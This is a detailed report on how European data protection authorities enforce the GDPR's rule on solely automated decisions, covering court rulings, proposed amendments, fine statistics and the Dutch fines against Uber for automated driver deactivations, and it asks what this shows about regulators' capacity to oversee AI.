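# What the enforcement of automated-decision rules under data protection law shows about regulators' capacity to oversee AI

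## The rule on automated decisions and the authorities that enforce it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. It covers only decisions with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a loan or the loss of a job. Independent public bodies called data protection authorities, at least one in each member state, have enforced the GDPR since 25 May 2018. They hear complaints, investigate companies and government offices, and can impose fines.

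The rule is narrow, and much of the authorities' work concerns other matters, such as marketing emails, security cameras and leaked customer records. But the rule gave public regulators an early legal duty to examine decision-making software that somebody else owns, work out how it treats people, and order changes. Governments now expect regulators to oversee far more capable AI, in the EU partly under the AI Act of 2024. Eight years of enforcing the rule may help show whether regulators could do so. The rule's wording comes first here because many of the later problems stem from it.

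### What Article 22 covers

Decades before the GDPR, a French law of 1978 limited decisions based solely on automatic processing, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the idea in Article 15. That article applied where software evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The directive took effect only through each country's own legislation, whereas the GDPR applies directly in every member state. The GDPR also dropped the condition that the software must evaluate a personal trait, added explicit consent as a ground for automated decisions, and introduced much larger fines for breaking the rule.

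Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This expressly includes decisions based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. The decision is easy to identify in these cases because one organisation handles the whole process. It is much less clear which step is the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it, a question that reached the EU's highest court.

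"Solely" causes more difficulty in practice. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement". Lawyers commonly use this phrase, but it does not appear in Article 22. It goes back to guidelines that the national authorities issued jointly and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body in which the authorities coordinate, later endorsed them. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid the rule by adding token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. The reviewer also needs enough time to do this properly.

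A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by stopping a benefit, cancelling a contract or refusing entry to a country. The rule also covers decisions with "similarly significant" effects, such as those on credit, employment, education and health care. Most targeted advertising does not have such effects, but the authorities' guidelines allow exceptions, for instance when an advertiser exploits a person's known vulnerabilities.

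A decision that meets all these conditions is unlawful unless one of three exceptions covers it:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Businesses rely mostly on the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. The authorities have read that word strictly. A decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method, which may include review by an employee. Consent, another exception, counts only if the person gives it freely, which is doubtful when refusing means going without the service.

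An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, that statute must provide the safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion.

Articles 13 to 15 add duties to inform. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. In each case the organisation must tell the person that it uses automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for that person. For years lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation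 of the individual result.

### A refused loan, and a clerk who signs

Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000. Software uses her income, address history and repayment record to estimate a 9% chance that she will default. The bank's limit is 6%, so the software sends a refusal within seconds, without any employee looking at her application.

The refusal is a decision because it settles her application, and software alone produced it. Its effect is significant, since the preamble to the GDPR uses this example. Article 22 therefore applies, and the bank needs an exception. It will probably argue that the automated decision is necessary for entering into a contract because it cannot handle thousands of online applications otherwise. An authority could answer that banks employed loan officers for a long time and could do so again, at least for refusals. If the bank relies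 on consent instead, the authority will ask whether she had any other way to apply. If no exception holds, the refusal is unlawful even if the software was right about her finances. If one does hold, the bank must still offer her a human review and a chance to contest the refusal, and it must explain the logic behind the decision if she asks.

Now change one fact: a clerk has to sign every refusal before it goes out.

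If the clerk reads the file, can ask for a recent payslip and sometimes approves a loan that the software recommended refusing, then a person has made the decision with the help of software, and Article 22 does not apply. The bank needs no exception and does not have to offer the applicant human review under that article, though it must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. If instead the clerk receives 300 files in a seven-hour day, which leaves 84 seconds for each, sees little besides the score and has never overturned a refusal, the authorities would still treat the decision as automated, despite the clerk's signature.

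The applicant would receive the same letter from either bank. She cannot see how long the clerk spent on her file, so she may never learn that she had grounds for a complaint. To tell the two banks apart, an authority needs facts from inside them: what the clerk's screen shows, how many files each clerk handles, and how often clerks change the outcome. Even these facts can mislead, since an overturn rate near zero suggests that clerks approve the model's decisions without really reviewing them, but careful clerks would also find little to correct if the model were good.

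Much depends on who has to prove whether a human meaningfully reviewed a decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. When the company bears the burden of proof, missing records count against it. A regulator who had to prove from outside that no real review took place would have a much harder job.

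The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, closes part of the gap for loans. It lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a clerk also takes part. No similar law covers most other kinds of decision.

### Two rulings that widened the rule

The EU's Court of Justice, whose reading of EU law binds national courts and authorities, addressed the problem of split decisions in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, computes scores that predict whether people will pay their debts and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit based on such information, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but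 withheld the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, so she sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. SCHUFA had argued that it only prepared decisions and that its customers made them. If the Court had accepted this, Article 22 might not have covered either company, because the lender could have said that its staff made the decision and SCHUFA could have said that it made none. The lender would also have been unable to explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

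The Court also settled an older argument over whether the phrase "right not to be subject to" means that a person must object before the rule has any effect. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that nobody has to invoke it individually. An authority can therefore pursue a breach that no applicant has noticed, which matters a good deal in the clerk's case.

The ruling's reach depends on the meaning of "draws strongly", for which the Court set no numerical threshold. In the German case, the referring court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The question is harder when a lender combines the score with its own account data and several other sources, and an authority can answer it only with evidence of how that lender behaves. The scoring agency's legal position therefore depends on facts in the files of its customers, the lenders.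 The Court also did not have to decide what happens when a bank computes the score itself and a clerk follows it. The reasoning about strong reliance would seem to apply there too, but the concern about a gap in legal protection between two companies would not.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned how much a person must be told about how an automated decision was made. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the check, to give her meaningful information about its logic. The company challenged the order in court and lost, but when the customer asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city concluded that the company had already disclosed enough. Another court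 then asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to disclose.

The Court answered that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. The loan applicant, for example, could be told that €300 more in monthly income would have brought her under the 6% ceiling.

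The Court held that the disclosure of trade secrets must be decided case by case. A company that considers the information protected must hand it to the authority or the court, which then weighs the interests involved. This helps applicants but gives authorities more work, because their staff must read the contested material and judge whether the plain-language explanation matches what the software did.

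### The rule in December 2026

Article 22 still has the wording that took effect in 2018, but an attempt to change it is under way. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to several digital laws, according to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a European Parliament page that tracks the file. One amendment would have reworded Article 22 to say that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases already allowed. It would also have let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

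Critics focused on the recasting of the rule from a ban to a permission. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, says this departs from the general ban and would make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two versions are logically close, since "not unless" and "only where" forbid the same things. The framing could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and may be less strict about the conditions of a permission. The words about contracts would have a more direct effect, because they would remove the authority's best argument against the bank, which is that loan officers could do the work.

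Turki reports that two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that had already ended in enforcement or a successful claim. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence in the deactivation case, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have made the decisions. This legal argument comes from an institute with a side in the debate, and no court has tested it. The Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment.

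The member states then reversed part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the Council, the institution in which national governments negotiate EU laws, because the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, confirms that the compromise preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The same note moves the point about contracts to recital 38, in the preamble. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, that recital provides that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one, but the recital does not call for a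 comparison with a human decision-maker, such as a loan officer.

The Council therefore restored the prohibition but kept much of the loosening. Although a recital cannot override an article, courts and authorities use recitals to interpret words such as "necessary", and a bank's lawyers would certainly cite this one.

The May draft also affects how breaches come to light. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could include a worker's request for evidence in an employment dispute. The Council's text requires the organisation to show an abusive intention. It would also let authorities that can show such an intention charge for complaints or decline to act on them.

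Governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the main GDPR changes in that position and does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having returned to the old structure in the spring, but it does not establish that the May wording survived unchanged. Parliament has yet to agree its own position. *Ranking*, in which the Austrian privacy group noyb grades members of the European Parliament, draws on more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and ePrivacy parts alone. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text.

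Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. These remove the general prohibition on solely automated decisions for ordinary personal data. A British lender can now refuse a loan by software without fitting into one of the three exceptions, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data (one newly created basis does not qualify). It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictive approach still applies to sensitive data. The Act also makes "meaningful human involvement" the statutory test of whether a decision is solely automated, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. The British regulator therefore mainly has to check whether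 the safeguards work, while an EU authority must first decide whether the organisation was entitled to automate the decision at all.

### What an authority can do, and how to judge whether it can do it

The authorities have broad formal powers. They can order an organisation to hand over information, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and computing equipment, subject to national procedural law. They can act on a complaint or open an investigation on their own initiative. If they find a breach, they can issue a reprimand, order the organisation to make its system comply, or restrict or even ban the processing. For companies that operate in several member states, one national authority takes the lead under a procedure known as the one-stop shop.

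The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 or the duties to inform is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €2 billion. A lender with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €20 million, because 4% of its turnover is only €4 million. Failing to carry out a required risk assessment before launching an automated-decision system carries a lower maximum of €10 million or 2% of turnover. Each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies. Authorities cannot award compensation, so the loan applicant would have to go to court for it.

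Legal powers are only part of capacity. Whether a regulator can use them against a real system comes down to five tests:

- Detection: does the authority find out about breaches, including those that the people affected cannot see?
- Technical examination: can its staff establish what the software did, and how much the humans around it influenced the result?
- Speed: does it decide while the system is still in use and the outcome still matters to the people concerned?
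- Survival on appeal: do its findings and penalties hold up when the company takes them to court?
- Effect on behaviour: does the company change how it makes decisions, and do others in the same position follow?

The clerk's signature mainly tests the authority's capacity for detection and technical examination. Speed matters more with software than with most things regulators inspect, because the bank may have replaced its scoring model twice before the authority finishes examining the version that rejected the applicant. Effect on behaviour is the hardest to observe, because a bank can pay its fine and hire another clerk but still refuse the same people.

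An authority can also do well on one test at the expense of another. If it takes up only simple, well-documented breaches, it will work quickly and rarely lose in court, but it will leave difficult systems unexamined. A poor result may have causes other than weak capacity, such as a vague rule or a deliberate choice to assign scarce staff elsewhere. Case numbers are also hard to interpret, since a year with few decisions on Article 22 could mean that most organisations complied or that many breaches went undetected.

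## How many cases there are and how much is fined

Data protection authorities in 30 countries imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, according to the country figures in *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for that year. The reported amounts add up to €1,160,958,216. The countries are the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR.

The text beside the table gives a lower total, €1,145,760,374. The gap of €15,197,842 equals the difference between Poland's amount (€15,338,842) and the Czech Republic's (€141,000). Someone probably first entered the Czech figure for Poland too, then corrected the table but not the text. The gap is only 1.3%, so it hardly affects what follows, but anyone who quotes an official total for 2025 should say which one.

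### A few huge fines and a great many small ones

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany (all authorities) | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €78,800 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,300 |
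| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Other 23 countries | 514 | €33.4 million | €64,900 |

Ireland and France imposed 4% of the fines, which make up nearly nine tenths of the total value. Four fines, none of which concerned automated decisions, account for 87% of the European total. One is a €530 million fine against TikTok for transferring users' data to China, which makes up almost all of Ireland's total. The other three, which make up most of France's total, were imposed in September 2025 on two Google companies and the online retailer Infinite Styles, and add up to €475 million. Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*, a table that a compliance company copied from a law firm's database, gives French national law as the basis for the three French fines and lists no GDPR article. Without the four fines, the average fine drops from about €537,000 to about €72,000.

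Slovakia imposed a quarter of all the fines, but they made up 0.04% of the money. These figures alone are consistent with either an efficient office that deals with hundreds of routine breaches a year or penalties too small for those fined to care about. Location explains much of Ireland's total. Many large technology companies have their main EU establishment there, so the Irish authority leads their cross-border cases, including TikTok's, which would not go to Slovakia even if its officials were equally skilled.

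Annual totals also depend on when cases close. Ireland opened the TikTok inquiry in September 2021 and finished it in April 2025, but the whole fine counts toward 2025. The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for transferring driver data to the United States. In 2025 it issued four fines totaling €1.2 million, and in August 2026 it fined Uber again, for nearly €825 million. These swings are poor evidence that the authority's capacity fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026.

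National procedure also distorts the comparison. In Denmark, the data protection authority proposes a fine and a court sets the amount. The annual report puts Denmark's total for 2025 at €13,300, but it also describes a case concluded that year in which a court raised a furniture company's fine from about €13,300 to about €200,700. The table seems to contain the amount from before the increase.

So a high number of cases may reflect many easy ones, and a high total in fines may reflect where one company is based. Neither figure measures how well an authority can examine software. The table also does not break fines down by article, so it cannot show how many concerned automated decisions.

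### Totals since 2018

Before the GDPR, each country set its own level of fines. Some capped them at a couple of thousand euros, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview that expected the first GDPR fines to fall far short of nine figures. Total fines have since grown enormously, but the published totals differ.

The law firm CMS runs the best-known database of GDPR fines, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Its *Executive Summary* (2026) puts the total at about €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. The database then held 3,062 cases, 2,685 of them with complete information on the amount, date and organisation. By June 2026 it had reached 3,195 cases and €6.31 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a higher total from another law firm, DLA Piper, of about €7.1 billion as of January 2026, including €4.04 billion from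 Ireland.

A single case probably explains most of the difference of about €1 billion between the two firms' totals. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon, and CMS appears to have removed it. CMS's total rose by only €487.6 million in a year, less than the TikTok fine alone, which is hard to explain unless a large fine was removed. Adding the Amazon fine back brings CMS's total to about €6.86 billion and leaves a gap of roughly €250 million, small enough to come from different cut-off dates and rules about what to include. The tracker covers British fines, for instance, and some fines under national laws on cookies and electronic marketing.

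The gap between the tracker and the official count is much wider. CMS added 440 complete entries between its 2025 and 2026 editions, while the authorities imposed 2,161 fines in 2025 alone. Some of the new entries concern older fines, so the tracker probably captures fewer than one fine in five, although the periods do not match exactly. It captures a much larger share of the total value, because the news covers fines of hundreds of millions but not small ones, such as Slovak fines of €865.

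### Looking for Article 22

Individual entries in the tracker show why fines for automated decisions are hard to count, even though users can filter by GDPR article.

Captain Compliance's copy dates from autumn 2025. Of its 116 newest entries, numbered 2790 to 2905, one (0.9%) lists Article 22 among the articles cited. Seventeen list Article 15, the right of access to one's data, and 12 list Article 17, the right to have data erased.

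The only hit is a €200 fine that the Czech authority imposed on a self-employed person in March 2021 for breaching seven articles at once. The tracker lists it under "insufficient legal basis for data processing". This person may have run an automated decision system, but it seems at least as likely that the authority added Article 22 to the end of a list of neglected duties.

The same 116 entries include a German fine of €492,000 from 30 September 2025, with the articles listed as "Unknown". The date, country and amount match a case in the EDPB's annual report. The Hamburg authority had fined a financial company because its software rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings and the company then failed to explain the refusals properly. The report names Article 22. A search by article would therefore miss this fine but find the €200 one.

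The 0.9% can't be extended to all 3,195 cases because the 116 entries aren't a representative sample. They are in the order in which CMS added them, and 47 are Czech fines from 2019 to 2023 that were added in a batch. Another eight, including Hamburg's, list no article. Filtering the full database would remove the sampling problem but wouldn't fill in the missing article numbers, so the result would still be unreliable for a rule with so few cases. The result would also need a date, because the database is refreshed hourly, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *What's new* page. Article totals can exceed the number of fines because the tracker counts a fine once under each article cited, as its *Analytics* page explains.

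The main alternative is GDPRhub, a wiki run by noyb that summarises decisions, including those without a fine. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) describes it as holding more than 2,000 national cases, and a search for "cookie" returned 287 relevant ones. A similar search for "automated decision" would find cases like Hamburg's even if nobody had recorded the article number. But it would also find cases in which an authority examined a system and decided that Article 22 did not apply, so someone would have to read every result.

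Even an official citation of Article 22 needs checking, because the case may not be mainly about automated decisions. The EDPB's register of final cross-border decisions lists Article 22 among the main legal references for one Irish decision from 2024, alongside the rights of access, erasure, restriction, portability and objection. This list suggests that the case was about how a company handled people's rights in general.

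### Two older collections

Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020), in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, made an early attempt to find out which articles the authorities used. They noted that the EU had no common database of national decisions and took their cases from a law firm's online archive. On 24 September 2020 they collected 294 cases, about 73% of the archive, keeping only those with complete information and a formal document on an authority's website. The articles that came up most often were Article 5 (general principles), Article 6 (lawful grounds for using data) and Article 32 (security).

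The study covers the GDPR's first two years, before any of the large fines for automated decisions. Its sample leaned heavily towards Spain and probably had too few German cases, and scanned documents had to be left out, including Portugal's. But the same three subjects still head CMS's list of reasons for significant fines in 2026.

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, selects documents by subject rather than by article number. It gathers more than 70 documents from 18 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EU's data protection supervisor. They cover school facial recognition, exam monitoring, job screening, welfare fraud detection, credit scoring and the management of platform workers.

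Nineteen of the documents in this collection are court rulings, and the rest are a mix of enforcement decisions, individual opinions and general guidance. Some of the material is older than the GDPR, and many of the systems fell outside Article 22, so it is wrong to cite the collection as 70 Article 22 cases, as people sometimes do. The researchers looked for instructive cases and did not try to count them all, so the collection cannot be used to calculate a rate. It does show that by 2022 authorities in many countries had dealt with automated decisions, which a list of fines under Article 22 would largely miss.

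For comparison, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, counted 205 violations of the right to erasure in the GDPR's first five years, or one every nine days. Erasure should produce more cases, because nearly every organisation holds data that somebody may want deleted, whereas far fewer make important decisions by software alone. People who ask for deletion and get no answer also know that something went wrong, while people subject to an automated decision may not.

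### What one fine did to the series

On 24 August 2026 the French authority, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. Going by the top ten in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *GDPR Fines* from July 2026, this is the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023.

The Czech and Hamburg fines above add up to €492,200. Including the Uber case increases the number of cases from two to three and the total to €825,482,200, almost 1,700 times as much.

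These are not all the fines that involve Article 22, and Italy's authority had already applied it to the food delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho. But the missing fines barely affect the result. If all Article 22 fines before August 2026 totalled €20 million, they would have made up 0.3% of the €6.31 billion in the tracker in June. Adding Uber's fine to both figures would raise the share to about 12%, and Uber's fine would make up 98% of all the money ever fined under the article.

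PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at roughly 72% of everything the authorities imposed in 2025, or 71% if the figures in the EDPB's table are added up correctly. The complaint behind the case reached the French authority in 2020, so much of the surge that a chart of fines by year will show for 2026 reflects six years of work rather than a sudden turn to automated decisions. Any analysis of the trend should therefore show the number of cases separately and give the value of fines both with and without Uber.

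### What never reaches the statistics

Authorities do not publish every decision. In some countries publication itself counts as a penalty, so the authority needs a specific reason to publish. CMS thinks the true number of cases is much higher than its own count. Small fines are affected most, and nobody knows whether they involve automated decisions more or less often than large ones.

Fine statistics also leave out reprimands and orders, which can matter more than the money. In 2025 Ireland's authority fined the country's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over facial matching software and ordered it to stop using the biometric data within nine months unless it could find a valid legal basis. The fine is a minor expense for a ministry and the order could end the system, but only the fine appears in the table. Latvia's authority reprimanded 42 municipalities after a data breach and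 imposed obligations on them, none of which counts toward the national total.

Some complaints end without a ruling. noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that sent data to Google or Meta in the United States. According to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023), 73 were still pending and 13 had ended in a win, a partial win or a loss. The authority dropped ten more, mostly because the website no longer used the tool that sent the data. No database counts those ten, though the website had usually done what the complainant wanted. They concerned data transfers, but a bank that changed its scoring process after a letter from the authority would not be counted either. Some regulators prefer to work this way. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes interviews in which case officers at the British regulator favoured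 cooperation over confrontation.

Authorities also decide many cases about profiling under other articles. Hungary's authority fined a bank more than €650,000 for using AI to detect emotions in customers' phone calls, but did not assess Article 22, because the software only gave staff a basis for further action. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, a presentation of the Future of Privacy Forum's study, give Clearview AI as another example. Authorities found its facial recognition unlawful because the company had no legal ground for using the data. Authorities also decide cases under Article 5, which CMS calls a "catch-all provision" because its general principles cover duties that other articles spell out. An authority that can win on Article 5 has little reason to argue the harder question of whether a human was meaningfully involved.

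The largest omission may be breaches that nobody reports, such as loan refusals that a clerk signs without really reviewing them.

### Why the count might be low

One possible explanation is that companies comply. Fines can be large, companies have lawyers, and a bank may have added real human review to stay outside Article 22. A second is that the rule is narrow and most systems do not meet its conditions. A third is that breaches are common but the authorities do not find them.

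A random inspection could show which of these three explanations is right. Suppose an authority picked 100 lenders at random, used its powers to see how each one handled applications, and counted how many made decisions that Article 22 covers and how many of those broke the rule. If 80 were covered and three broke it, compliance is good. If only five were covered, the rule is narrow. If 80 were covered and 40 broke it, detection has failed. Statistics on fines include neither count, so all three explanations fit them equally well.

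The cookie banner study comes close to this design. It checked websites directly to see whether their banners offered a way to refuse, then tested whether compliance was correlated with the number of cases or with official guidance in each country. Only the authorities could use the same method for Article 22, because outside researchers can inspect a banner in a browser but cannot watch a lender's clerks at work.

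Court rulings offer a weaker test of whether the rule's narrow scope has kept the number of cases low. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 brought some scoring companies within the rule. If narrow scope was the reason, cases against such companies should have increased once investigations had time to finish. The two recent fines don't help test this, because Article 22 covered the Hamburg refusals under any interpretation (the preamble to the GDPR uses almost the same example) and the complaint against Uber came years before the judgment.

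The limited evidence suggests that the narrow rule and weak detection probably both explain the low number of fines. In the Hungarian bank case and in cases collected by the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities examined automated systems but decided the cases on other grounds. The comparison with access and erasure suggests that cases arise where people can see the breach. The Uber case fits this pattern, since a human rights association brought the complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers who knew they had lost access to their accounts. Good compliance is the explanation with the least evidence. Many companies may well comply, but a low number of fines doesn't show this unless someone has checked whether they comply.

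## Decisions on platform work

Platform work, such as taxi rides and food deliveries arranged through an app, has produced the largest fine under Article 22 and some of the most detailed investigations. This may be because workers notice at once when an app takes work away from them. The Dutch authority took action against Uber, and the Italian authority inspected the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, went to court in Amsterdam themselves.

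### How Uber's software deactivated drivers

Uber drivers need an account on the company's app to receive ride requests. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated some of these accounts automatically, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary of the Dutch decision. If the software flagged possible fraud, it deactivated the account temporarily. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

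The automated fraud checks flagged drivers suspected of taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters story *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A detour or an uncompleted trip can have an innocent cause, such as a closed road or a passenger who never turned up, and a person who looked at the trip might have spotted it.

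Passengers rate each ride from one to five stars. An average below 4.5 could formerly lead to a driver's exclusion, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), the Dutch authority's decision in an earlier case against Uber. That threshold is demanding, since a driver who gets one star from one passenger in seven and five stars from the rest averages 4.43.

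The authority found that the software made these decisions alone, and CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". A deactivated driver could no longer earn money through Uber, so the effect was significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

If no human took part, the authority did not have to decide whether a person's involvement was meaningful, as it would with the bank clerk who signs every refusal. It is less clear how the authority established the facts. It had not published the full decision by early September 2026, according to *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance firm Kaamel. In its announcement, the authority did not say whether Uber had relied on one of the three exceptions, such as contractual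 necessity.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and drivers can appeal Uber's decisions.

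Uber's records should show whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations. Uber has not clearly denied in its public comments that software alone imposed the temporary ones. The chance to appeal afterwards does not help Uber much on this point, because a later review cannot change how the original decision was made. A court may also have to decide whether a short loss of income is a "similarly significant" effect.

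### One complaint, three fines

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. Another 151 joined later, though some official summaries count 171 drivers in total and others 172. In September 2020 the group added a complaint about data transfers, which CNIL forwarded to the Netherlands in January 2021. CNIL also mentions additions made in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it eventually issued three separate fines.

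The €10 million fine of 11 December 2023 concerned the information Uber gave drivers about their data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) describes how investigators clicked through the menus of the drivers' app, opened the files Uber sent to drivers and read successive versions of its privacy notice. A driver who wanted a copy of his data had to go to "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", and take more steps to reach the form. Uber then sent the data as CSV files, a plain-text table format that can open as jumbled values and commas, with explanatory notes only in English. Uber argued that French drivers have to pass an exam that includes basic English. The authority replied that candidates could make up for a poor English score in other parts of the exam.

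These failings obstructed drivers' main way of finding out why Uber had blocked them. Uber made the form easier to reach in February 2022, almost two years before the fine.

The second fine, for €290 million, came on 22 July 2024, for transferring drivers' data to the United States. The defences listed in a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing are legal arguments. Uber argued, for example, that no transfer had taken place because drivers sent their data straight to the American company. To answer this, the authority had to know where the data went and which contracts covered it, but did not have to examine how the software judged drivers.

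Only the third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, dealt with the deactivations. It imposed the fine of €824,990,000. Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) also lists a €600,000 fine from 2018 in a separate matter. Including that one, the Dutch authority's four fines against Uber total €1,125,590,000.

The authority therefore finished the case about menus and notices first, then the one that involved a legal argument about data flows, and last the one about how Uber made decisions. This order is consistent with automated decisions being the hardest to investigate, but it is weak evidence. The authority has not published a timeline for the third case, and consulting other authorities or drafting a fine of this size could also have caused the delay.

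### How large the fine is, and for how many drivers

The authority put Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, PPC Land reports. The maximum fine was 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion. Uber's fine was about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum.

The authority based the maximum fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, the year before its decision, although the deactivations it punished had ended by 2022, when Uber was a smaller company. The delay therefore allowed for a larger fine but made the decision less useful to the drivers.

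Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. More than 126 drivers joined the complaint in France alone. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver.

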